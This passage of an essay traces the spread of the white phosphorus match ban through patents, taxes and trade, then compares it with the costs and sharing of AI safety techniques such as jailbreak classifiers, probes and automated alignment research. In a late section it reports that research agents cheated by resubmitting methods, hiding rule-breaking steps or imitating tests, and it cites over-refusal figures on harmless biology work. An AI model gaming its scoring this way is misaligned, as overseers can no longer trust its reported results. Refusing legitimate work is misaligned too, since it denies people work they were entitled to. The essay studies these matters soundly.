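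The same caution applies to the reassuring figures from the war. The United States had used 1,006 tons of white phosphorus by the armistice, mostly for smoke screens and incendiary weapons. This was almost seventeen times what the British match trade used in a year in the 1890s. Nobody reported a case of necrosis among the 20 to 40 people who filled munitions with it at a government plant, but they did this for only four or five months. In France, two people who made incendiary bombs developed the disease.

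Thomas Legge, Britain's chief medical inspector of factories, noted in his report for 1918 that phossy jaw had returned among people who prepared phosphorus. The match ban could not have prevented this, because makers of safety matches still needed red phosphorus made from white, and the workers who supplied them still faced some of the danger. Ward also describes a case in New Zealand's exterminator trade. New Zealand had been bound by the convention since 1916, but it did not apply to rat poison.

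### The treaty today

The convention is still in force, and the Verdragenbank gives no termination date. It lists 48 parties, but two of them, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, no longer exist. Adding New Zealand, whose own register still shows the treaty in force, brings the number of existing states to 47.

Most of the states that have joined since 1936 are former colonies, which had to decide whether they were still bound by commitments Britain or France had made on their behalf. Malta, Senegal, Cyprus, Mali and several others told the Swiss government that they were. Indonesia answered in December 1967 that it was not, so the Dutch notice of 1910 no longer covers Indonesia, one of the markets that once worried European exporters. Israel did not accept that it was bound by Britain's 1925 declaration for Palestine, and joined in its own right in 1968. The latest addition is Montenegro, which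 confirmed its membership in 2007.

The ILO's recommendation also remains in place, but probably not for much longer in its present form. In 2017 an ILO working group reviewed five old standards on single chemicals, including this one, and proposed combining them. In March 2024 the ILO's governing body put the subject on the agenda of the 2027 conference. The recommendation does not cover the uses white phosphorus still has in the chemical industry and in weapons, but a wider standard might. A new ILO standard would not end the Berne convention, which is a separate treaty that each member can leave only by giving notice to the Swiss government.

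## Why the phosphorus ban spread

One explanation is that the ban spread only once every match maker could use a safe substitute for free. The American case seems to support this, since Diamond gave up its patent in January 1911 and Congress imposed a prohibitive tax on white phosphorus matches the following year. But a safe substitute can exist without being free, and a simple model shows how each condition could affect the ban's spread.

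### A model of the makers' choices

In this invented example, a case of matches costs 100 to make with white phosphorus and 105 with the safe recipe, a gap based on the American estimate of at most 5 per cent. One firm owns the patent on the safe recipe, and any rival that uses it must pay a royalty of 4 a case, which raises the rival's cost to 109. Buyers will not pay more for the safe match.

Without a law, no manufacturer switches alone. Competitors using the old paste pay 100 a case, while the safe recipe would cost the patent owner 105 and a rival 109, including the royalty. If the owner gives up the patent, the rival's extra cost falls from 9 to 5, but the old paste is still cheaper. A free patent could make the rival switch without a law only if the safe recipe cost less than the old paste before the royalty. If it cost 98, for example, the royalty would raise it to 102, and removing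 the royalty would be enough.

Judging by the 1905 census figures in the Bureau of Labor survey, a 5 per cent difference in cost could deter a firm from giving up white phosphorus. American match makers spent $3.28 million on materials and $1.10 million on wages, and their matches were worth $5.65 million. That left $1.26 million for salaries, rent, other expenses and profit. An extra 5 per cent on materials and wages would have come to about $219,000, more than a sixth of what was left. This would have been a heavy burden for a firm that bore its share alone, but if all the firms had passed the cost on together, it would have come to about a quarter of a cent a year for each American.

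A tax raises the cost of the dangerous match. The patent owner switches to the safe match once the tax is more than 5, and so does a rival who can use the patent free. A rival who pays the royalty switches only when the tax is more than 9. In the table, the first number in each pair is the cost of the dangerous match with the tax, and the second is the cost of the safe one.

| Tax on the dangerous match | Patent owner | Rival who pays the royalty | Rival with a free patent |
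|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the old paste (100, 105) | Keeps the old paste (100, 109) | Keeps the old paste (100, 105) |
| 3 | Keeps the old paste (103, 105) | Keeps the old paste (103, 109) | Keeps the old paste (103, 105) |
| 6 | Switches (106, 105) | Keeps the old paste and pays the tax (106, 109) | Switches (106, 105) |
| 10 | Switches (110, 105) | Switches (110, 109) | Switches (110, 105) |

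With a tax of 10, every firm makes the safe match whether or not the patent is free to use. The royalty then matters mainly because it affects which firms support the law. Before the tax, all the firms had the same costs. Afterwards, the patent owner makes each case for 4 less than its rivals and also collects a royalty of 4 on every case they sell, so it has good reason to support the law and its rivals have good reason to oppose it. A complete ban has the same effect.

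If the patent is free, every firm pays 105 under the ban. They can raise their prices by 5 without losing customers to one another, so the rivals no longer have reason to object. But they also gain nothing from the ban unless it spares them some other expense, such as complying with the strict factory rules that Belgian and British makers disliked. The patent owner gains less from the ban than before.

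The royalty might not stay at 4. Without a law, the patent is worth nothing to a rival, who can make matches more cheaply with white phosphorus, but a prohibitive tax makes the patent essential. On the model's scale the American tax was about 400, so a rival could pay a royalty of up to 395 before the taxed match became cheaper. In practice, buyers would have turned to safety matches long before the royalty rose that high. Still, the independent American makers were right to worry about the terms of the licence, since they would need it only because of the law.

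Giving up the patent settles the quarrel between its owner and the other makers, but it does not remove foreign competition. Domestic makers whose matches cost 105 will still oppose a ban that lets in foreign matches costing 100. Even with an import ban, exporters will still object, because they must compete abroad against matches costing 100.

### Testing the claim against the dates

The American trade fits the model's first prediction, because a safe substitute was not enough to end the use of white phosphorus, even when the recipe was free to use. The company that had sold a safe match dropped it over a small difference in cost, and when the recipe became free in 1911, the reformers still thought they needed a law.

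Whether it was necessary is harder to determine. The table shows how many countries joined the phosphorus convention in each period, based on the Verdragenbank register with New Zealand and Danzig added. The second period begins with the surrender of the American patent on 28 January 1911, and the third after the ILO adopted its recommendation.

| Period | New members |
|---|---|
| November 1907 to January 1911 | 10 |
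| February 1911 to November 1919 | 3 |
| December 1919 to December 1923 | 13 |
| January 1924 to October 1936 | 9 |

Ten countries had joined the convention before Diamond gave up its patent, and only three more joined in the nearly nine years afterwards. The war partly explains the slowdown, but the pace had dropped well before 1914. In any case, an American patent applied only in the United States, so giving it up could not lower costs for a match maker in Belgium or Japan.

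The largest group of accessions came after the war and fits the claim better in one respect. Patents on sesquisulphide matches from the late 1890s had probably expired in most countries by 1919, so these governments could expect their match makers to be free to use the recipe. Many of them, however, joined several years after the patents had expired.

The national bans are a better test because governments adopted them under different conditions.

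| Ban | Harmless strike-anywhere match in use | Terms for other makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1872, and Denmark, 1874 | No | Does not apply | Held |
| Switzerland, 1879 | No | Does not apply | Repealed in 1882 |
| France, late 1890s | Yes | State monopoly, so no other makers | Held |
| Switzerland, 1898, Netherlands, 1901, and Germany, 1903 | Yes | Unclear | Held |
| Britain, 1908 | Yes | Licences at a nominal price | Held |
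| United States, 1912 (tax) | Yes | Free | Held |

The American law is the only one that was certainly passed after the recipe became free. Britain came close, and its example suggests that makers cared more about equal treatment than about paying nothing. If the royalty in the model fell from 4 to 0.2, a rival's disadvantage would be only 0.2 a case, hardly enough to justify a campaign against the law.

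Finland and Denmark are the clearest exceptions to the claim that countries banned white phosphorus only once they had a harmless substitute, since neither had a harmless strike-anywhere match. Both had the safety match, but so did other countries that went on using white phosphorus for decades. Counting the safety match as a substitute would therefore leave unexplained why most bans came so late.

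Of the bans in the table, all six adopted after a harmless strike-anywhere match became available stayed in force, compared with two of the three earlier ones. A substitute that people were willing to buy made a ban much safer for a government to adopt. With so few cases, this is only a tendency, and the later governments could also learn from the Swiss failure.

### Labour laws that had no substitute

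The night work convention shows that a labour treaty did not need a technical invention to gain support. Nearly twice as many governments signed it as signed the phosphorus convention, even though no machine could replace the women on the night shift at the same cost. They signed largely because most already had a similar law.

The association that ran the American match campaign also led the movement for insurance against accidents, illness and unemployment. Forty states passed accident compensation laws between 1911 and 1920. Moss argues that these laws passed despite competition between states because injured workers everywhere could already sue their employers, so compensation replaced an existing expense. A manufacturer of the time gave this as his reason for objecting more strongly to illness and unemployment insurance. Such insurance would have been a new expense for employers in whichever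 state acted first, and Moss thinks competition between states stopped it.

Congress removed that obstacle for unemployment insurance in the 1930s with a tax that worked much like the one on matches. The tax was 3 per cent of payrolls, but employers could offset 90 per cent of it by paying into a satisfactory state scheme. A state that refused to set one up would save its employers very little, because they would owe the federal tax instead. Every state had a scheme within two years.

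These laws spread without any new technique because their cost was small, already being incurred, or equal for all competitors. The same conditions help explain the spread of the phosphorus ban. The match trade differed in that chemists had helped keep the cost small by developing a substitute, sesquisulphide. The ban on imports and the cancelled patent made the cost more nearly equal among competitors.

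### Exports and the order in which countries joined

A country's exports predict whether it joined early better than anything about patents does. Six countries in Da Silva Lopes and Tomita's list for 1912–13 joined before the war, in order from the smallest exporter, Denmark, to the largest of the six, Norway. Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Sweden and Japan exported more than Norway, and none joined before 1920.

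This pattern needs some caution because most of the early members had joined before 1912, so their bans may have reduced their exports. It also leaves out countries such as France and Luxembourg. But it is consistent with what the exporting governments said at the time. It also helps explain why Austria did not join until 1921, after the empire had broken up, even though the lower house of parliament had asked the government for a ban in July 1908, according to the Bureau of Labor.

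British match makers, by contrast, could gain more from a ban than they lost. Britain exported 24,000 cases, or 1.2 million gross of boxes. In 1907 it had imported about 4 million gross that probably contained white phosphorus. Even if British makers had lost their entire export trade, they could have come out ahead by replacing a third of those imports. The import ban gave them a reason to want the law, which a free recipe alone could not do.

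Bismarck considered only how trade could hinder labour reform. Before the Berlin conference of 1890, he sent German ambassadors instructions, which Moss reprints in part, arguing that international competition prevented any one country from helping its workers without weakening its position abroad. If he was right, countries that traded more should have been slower to adopt labour laws.

Huberman and Meissner (2010), in *Riding the Wave of Trade*, found that trade helped labour laws spread before 1914. Scholars had usually explained these laws by each country's domestic politics. Huberman and Meissner compared pairs of countries year by year to see whether a country was more likely to adopt a law when a trading partner already had it. They found that access to a partner's market gave countries an important incentive to follow. A government that wanted to keep selling to a neighbour with stricter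 rules had a reason to match them.

The kind of trade mattered as much as the amount. The core countries of Europe did much of their trade within the same industries, for example by selling one another different kinds of cloth, and they tended to copy one another's labour laws. Countries in the New World exported less differentiated goods and faced only weak pressure to copy their trading partners.

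According to their summary on the economic policy website VoxEU, Huberman and Meissner studied five kinds of law: factory inspection, minimum ages for children, maximum hours for women, limits on women's night work and accident compensation. Phosphorus bans were not among them, so their results do not directly cover the match trade.

Still, market access seems to have influenced Norway. Its factories could export white phosphorus matches to Britain until the British import ban took effect in 1910, and the United States closed its market in January 1913. In 1907, Sweden and Norway together had supplied almost two-thirds of US match imports by value ($128,637 of $201,486), though many of these were probably safety matches. By the time Norway joined the convention in July 1914, white phosphorus had become less useful to its exporters, although no record shows that this was the deciding factor.

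Japan's main customers, China and India, were still outside the convention and put little pressure on Japan to change. This reconciles Bismarck's fear with Huberman and Meissner's finding, at least for matches. Whether trade encouraged a government to ban white phosphorus or to wait depended on whether its trading partners had already banned it.

Huberman and Meissner conclude on VoxEU that more trade and better social protection could go together even without a multilateral institution. The first phosphorus bans support this, since five of the seven signatories of 1906 had already introduced bans on their own. The behaviour of the large exporters does not support it, because most of them waited until an international organisation supported the treaty and their competitors were joining too.

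### Large firms, campaigners and a visible disease

Agreement was easier where the industry was concentrated in a few firms. The British Home Office could negotiate with the ten firms that still used white phosphorus, and the American reformers had only 16 factories to deal with. Inspectors could also watch a few large works more easily than hundreds of workshops and kitchens. The first Swiss ban failed in a trade of many small makers, but the second held in much the same trade once a better match was available.

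But large firms could also use their strength to delay a ban. Sweden refused to sign the phosphorus convention three years after its large match firms merged. The United States had only 22 match factories by 1900 and did nothing about phosphorus matches for another decade. Concentration seems to have made it easier for makers who agreed with each other to act together, whether they supported a ban or opposed it.

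The match trade's small size also helped the ban spread. The American industry employed 3,185 wage-earners in 1905, so even a badly designed law could not have harmed the national economy much. For the same reason, few politicians had cause to think about match factories unless someone raised the subject.

Campaigners took the initiative in getting white phosphorus matches banned. The International Association chose phosphorus as one of its first two subjects, and John Andrews found the American cases that manufacturers had denied. Moss thinks the companies relied on reformers to act first. He contrasts this account with those of the historians Gabriel Kolko and James Weinstein, who portray business leaders as the dominant force behind reform in this period. The history of the unused safe match supports Moss, because the company that made it had good reason to want a uniform law but apparently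 did not campaign for one until Andrews's inquiry.

But the same American association failed to get health insurance past the states in these years. Its leaders were just as organised in that campaign, but they were asking employers in one state to accept a new cost that competitors elsewhere would escape. Organisation probably explains who brought about the match law and when, but the makers did not stop it because its cost was low and fell on all of them equally.

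Phossy jaw also gave campaigners unusually strong evidence. Lung disease or lead poisoning could have several causes, but a match worker's loss of a jaw was hard to attribute to anything other than the work. The Bureau of Labor records that a few small factories in Vienna sent 126 people to hospital with the disease within ten years, around the time governments began to regulate the trade.

The horror of the disease did not bring quick action by itself. A surgeon described nine serious cases in New York City in the mid-1850s, and a letter to the *New York Evening Post* reported another twelve in 1864, but Congress did not act until 1912. The managers of one American factory worked with white phosphorus for five years without suspecting it was harmful, until several employees fell ill at almost the same time.

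The American fireworks industry of the 1920s helps distinguish between some of these explanations. It used the same poison, which caused the same disease, in only three factories. Ward also found reports of 18 fires or explosions from phosphorus fireworks in fifteen years. One large distributor had refused to sell them, but in 1925 no federal law stopped factories from making them. A terrible disease in an industry with few manufacturers was not enough to produce a law. Nobody had yet run a campaign like Andrews's for the fireworks workers.

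### The ILO and the white lead convention

The 13 accessions between December 1919 and December 1923 suggest that the ILO helped the phosphorus ban start spreading again, though some of those governments would probably have joined anyway. The ILO's next attempt to ban an industrial poison helps show how much influence it had.

White lead, a pigment in house paint, poisoned the painters who mixed it, brushed it on and rubbed it down between coats. In November 1921, two years after the phosphorus recommendation, the International Labour Conference adopted the White Lead (Painting) Convention. Painters could use other white pigments, chiefly zinc white and lithopone (a mixture of zinc and barium compounds), but people in the trade disagreed about whether these covered as well and lasted as long as white lead, especially outdoors.

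The convention reflected this disagreement. It banned white lead only for painting the inside of buildings, and allowed exceptions for railway stations and industrial buildings where the authorities considered white lead necessary. For other work, governments had to regulate its use. The ban would begin six years after the conference. The phosphorus convention, by contrast, had no exceptions for particular kinds of match or customer.

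The white lead convention came into force in August 1923. More than 20 states had ratified it by the end of 1936, about as many as had joined the phosphorus convention since the war. But Britain, Germany, Japan, China, India and the United States had still not ratified it in 2017. The first five had joined the phosphorus convention, and the United States had its own tax on white phosphorus matches. All six had large industries that mined lead, refined it or made products from it.

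Thomas Legge, the chief doctor of Britain's factory inspectorate, warned in 1918 that phossy jaw was returning among phosphorus workers. He resigned in 1926 because the government would not ratify the white lead convention. The government chose to regulate lead paint instead, as it had once chosen to regulate white phosphorus.

Japan, China and India are the most useful cases for judging the ILO's influence. All three joined the phosphorus convention within about four years of the ILO's recommendation, yet none accepted the ban on white lead. The ILO could persuade governments to consider a treaty but could not make them accept one they thought too expensive or unnecessary. Its part in the phosphorus accessions therefore probably depended on safe matches already being common and cheap to make.

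The stronger objection to a ban on white lead came from the pigment makers, who would lose much of their market and could not make zinc white out of lead. Foreign competition is a weaker explanation, because a house has to be painted where it stands, and a painter in London did not lose work to a painter in Osaka who used a cheaper or better pigment. In that respect, white lead should have been easier to ban than white phosphorus matches.

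Match makers faced a much smaller change. They could go on selling strike-anywhere matches, in the same boxes and from nearly the same machines, after replacing one ingredient of the paste. Even the works that supplied white phosphorus kept some of their trade. Besides keeping the price down, the substitute left almost every firm in the trade with a business after the ban, which probably weakened opposition as much as the release of any patent did.

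## What AI safety techniques cost and how they are shared in 2025 and 2026

AI developers face a choice like the match makers'. A safety technique makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, or shows whether it would. Using one can take more computing power, delay a release or make the product less useful, and researchers call this burden the safety tax, or alignment tax. An American match company gave up its harmless match over a cost difference of less than 5 per cent. One important AI safety technique added almost 24 per cent to computing costs in early 2025 and about 1 per cent a year later.

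Most of these techniques apply to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Some developers only sell access to their models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it.

Safety techniques fall into four kinds, and developers pay for them at different times.

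| Kind of technique | What it does | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Changes how the model behaves | Once for each model, before release |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | Blocks dangerous questions and answers | Every time someone uses the model |
| Test or auditing tool | Looks for bad behaviour | Each time the developer tests a model |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Looks for signs of harm in the model's own calculations | Mostly while building the method |

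A filter resembles the safe match paste most closely, because its cost falls on every unit sold.

### How a filter became cheaper

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its filter in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) designed it to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. They were most concerned about help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

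The team first wrote a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on buying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of both kinds, and the team used them to train two classifiers, smaller models that sort text into harmful and harmless. One checked the user's question, and the other checked Claude's answer as it was being written and could stop it.

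Running the classifiers took 23.7 per cent more computing power than running the model alone. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, but the increase was not statistically significant.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described the successor. The first change replaced the two classifiers with one that read each answer together with its question, which increased the filter's computation by half.

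They then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The small classifier checked everything, at about a third of the larger one's cost, and passed on only the roughly 10 per cent of exchanges that looked suspicious. If the large classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost of the pair is:

1/3 + (10% × 1) ≈ 0.43.

The small classifier accounts for about 77 per cent of this, which matches the share the team reported. Newer models and better engineering also helped, and the updated large classifier alone cost a third as much to run as its predecessor. Together these changes cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

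The last saving came from using the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model produces as it generates text and normally discards after one use. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation, because the model has already done most of the calculation. In the final system, a probe screens all exchanges, and a classifier and a probe together judge the ones that are flagged.

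OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, reproduces the paper's comparison of the four systems.

| System | Computing cost (earlier filter = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter with two classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier followed by a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 3.5 | 0.050% |

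If the earlier filter added 23.7 per cent to computing costs, a system that cost 3.5 per cent as much would add about 0.8 per cent. This is close to the roughly 1 per cent given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. However, Anthropic calculated that figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

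The improvement in refusals is much less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those figures come from different models and different samples. The table compares the systems more directly, and there refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals than those systems produced in return for a filter that used much less compute and gave better protection in its tests.

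An average over all users also hides the burden on people whose legitimate work resembles something dangerous. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only one harmless sequence, on the ground that it contained invalid codes, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the 0.05 per cent, because the test consisted entirely of sensitive biology and the refusals may have come from the models' training as well as from filters. But they suggest that the safety tax could be far higher for a biologist than for the average user.

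### Filters and probes at other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a similar arrangement for its Gemini models. According to *Exstill* (2026), a study of processor design, its probe passes about 8 per cent of traffic to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the two perform better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Google's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cunningham and others at Anthropic that a probe backed by a language model does most of what the language model can do alone, with little more computation than the probe needs. It also traces the idea to a 2001 method for recognising objects in pictures, in which a quick first check discarded most of the images. Google may therefore have arrived at the design independently, but each company can now read about the other's method.

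A probe's learned weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer that reads about another's probe still has to train its own. Google's engineers had the most difficulty getting probes to work on long inputs as well as short ones. A business that only rents access to a model usually cannot see the activations, so it depends on the developer to run the probe.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight filter models that others can run themselves. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell them without payment. It also grants permission to use any of the contributors' patents that the released material would otherwise infringe. The user writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a piece of text breaks it. A small firm can therefore change its rules without training a new classifier.

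This flexibility makes the filter slow and expensive to run. *Exstill* describes how OpenAI limits the cost of its own version, Safety Reasoner, by using smaller classifiers to choose what it assesses. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner separately from the conversation to avoid keeping the user waiting, so a harmful answer could reach the user before the check is complete.

When OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) wherever the model used tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring takes significant computing power but gave no percentage. The 1 per cent figure for Anthropic's filter is therefore a poor guide to how much computing is needed to supervise a model that acts for hours on its own.

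*Exstill* also finds that the filters anyone can download follow the same pattern as those of the three large companies. Developers of open-weight models, including Chinese developers, can use these filters, but their availability is weak evidence that developers do use them. Chinese companies that sell access to their own models could run the filters on their servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any filter, whatever its developer recommends.

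### Training methods and automated researchers

A training method does not usually make a model more expensive to run, but developers have to find a method that works and apply it, and the finished model may lose some ability. Researchers often publish these methods, sometimes with the code. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton released an AI agent, described in *A3*, that repairs faults in other models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The faults it repairs include political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

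A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could find new training methods on their own. They chose ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and breaches of privacy.

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one high-end chip, and a separate program scored the result. Another program checked the agents' code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

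The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75 per cent. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any one of the results did not improve. They also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

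The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' method closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck.

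The difference in cost is easier to interpret. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost:

5 × 48 × $4 = $960.

This does not include the cost of the chips for training or the people needed to choose and check the tests beforehand. One researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours. Looking for a training method is therefore cheap for an AI company when the fault already has good tests.

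The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those results. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, while others hid a step that broke the rules or built training data that imitated the tests.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best method used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The trial measured only the ten chosen faults, so it does not show that a company could replace its normal safety training with such a small set of examples. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

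Anthropic released the agents' working environment so that others could use it on their own models. The experiments included several Chinese open-weight models. The agents worked on small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They also spent a week on each of two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-32B, and reduced all ten faults together. Chinese developers could evidently use these methods, but the people who applied them in these experiments were mostly at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

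### Tests that companies share

Tests are easier to share than filters or probes, because many of them require only sending a model questions and reading its answers. Anthropic's Petri is an open-source auditing tool that checks for bad behaviour by putting a model through staged situations in multi-turn conversations. Chen and colleagues used it to check whether their trained models behaved better outside the standard tests. Since most of these researchers worked with Anthropic, their use of Petri does not show that Anthropic's competitors have adopted it.

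Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results that August. Each got an outside opinion from people who knew how to look for faults, without having to hand over its weights.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It then added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A competitor that had adopted Anthropic's earlier tests would presumably have missed such problems too.

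### The Frontier Model Forum

Some information is too sensitive to publish, and the largest American developers exchange it privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

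The agreement is voluntary and covers weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, designing tests and creating training data to correct known safety gaps. A member may not use the information simply to make a better product.

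Under the agreement, members therefore mainly share the problems that safety techniques have to solve, though they also share some techniques. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to invite other leading AI companies to join. These are the Forum's own claims, and it did not say how much each member had contributed or which safeguards had changed.

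The exchange also serves the members' commercial interests. In April 2026 LB.ua's *OpenAI Anthropic і Google обєднуються для боротьби з копіюванням ШІ-моделей китайськими компаніями* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models. The three companies object to distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers, when it breaks their terms of use. They argue that it takes business from them and can produce copies without the original's safeguards. Because these members treat Chinese developers partly as a threat, they are unlikely to use the Forum to share safety techniques with those developers.

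### What holds sharing back

Security is the clearest reason to keep a technique private. Sharma and colleagues described their filter in general terms but left out some details, since an attacker could use a full description to look for gaps. The Forum also has tools that it wants to share with other developers but considers too dangerous to publish. The recipe for a safe match paste carried no such risk, because knowing it did not help anyone make the paste poisonous.

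Companies also have commercial reasons not to share information. The Forum warns that members will share less if they fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of an advantage over competitors. It wants governments to ensure that discussing a problem privately does not automatically create a duty to report it. The 2025 online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggested that companies might more readily approve sharing sensitive safety research with one another than publishing it. The comment also pointed out that the full agreement was secret, which made it hard to judge whether anyone could enforce it.

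Competition law received the most attention in 2026. American law forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* notes that the competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The Justice Department accepted comments until 24 April. That month the acting head of its antitrust division said he did not want AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

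In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow some safety discussions. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, who objected to a few large firms writing the rules under a waiver. Small American match makers had distrusted Diamond's licence for much the same reason.

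OpenAI did not think a waiver was necessary. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Several current and former officials agreed that existing law allowed such cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The same reasoning should cover sharing a jailbreak or a way of blocking it, but is much less likely to protect an agreement about when to release models or how fast to develop them.

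So competition law probably does little to prevent companies from sharing a safety technique, though uncertainty may make their lawyers cautious, and private parties could sue even if the government did not. It can also punish companies for agreeing to withhold a safe technique. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

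Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported that lawmakers were still negotiating the final version of that bill in November.

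A developer that obtains a technique still needs the skill and computing power to use it. It has to train classifiers or probes for its own models, test them on its own traffic and keep updating them as attackers adapt. A filter that adds 1 per cent to Anthropic's costs could be a much heavier burden for a firm with fewer engineers and users, because building it takes a small firm as much work as a large one.

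Patents seem to matter much less for AI safety techniques than they did for matches. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists intellectual property and trade secrets among the legal risks for companies that coordinate their development, but gives most weight to competition law. A developer that wanted to copy Anthropic's filter would probably be hindered more by details missing from the published description than by a patent.

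## Where the match case fits AI and where it does not

Diamond gave up a patent in 1911 so that other match makers could use its recipe. An AI company could not do the same for AI safety, because patents do little to stop developers from copying one another's safety techniques. Even with the recipe free, the match trade needed a tax. The match case is therefore useful for AI only if developers share the match makers' fear of acting alone, and if some law or agreement could spread the burden among them as evenly as the tax did.

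### A cost that falls on one firm

Anthropic's filter adds only about 1 per cent to computing costs, compared with up to 5 per cent for the safe match. People probably choose between AI models more on quality than on small differences in price. The largest American developers already run such filters without waiting for a law. But developers do face the match makers' problem when safety work slows them down.

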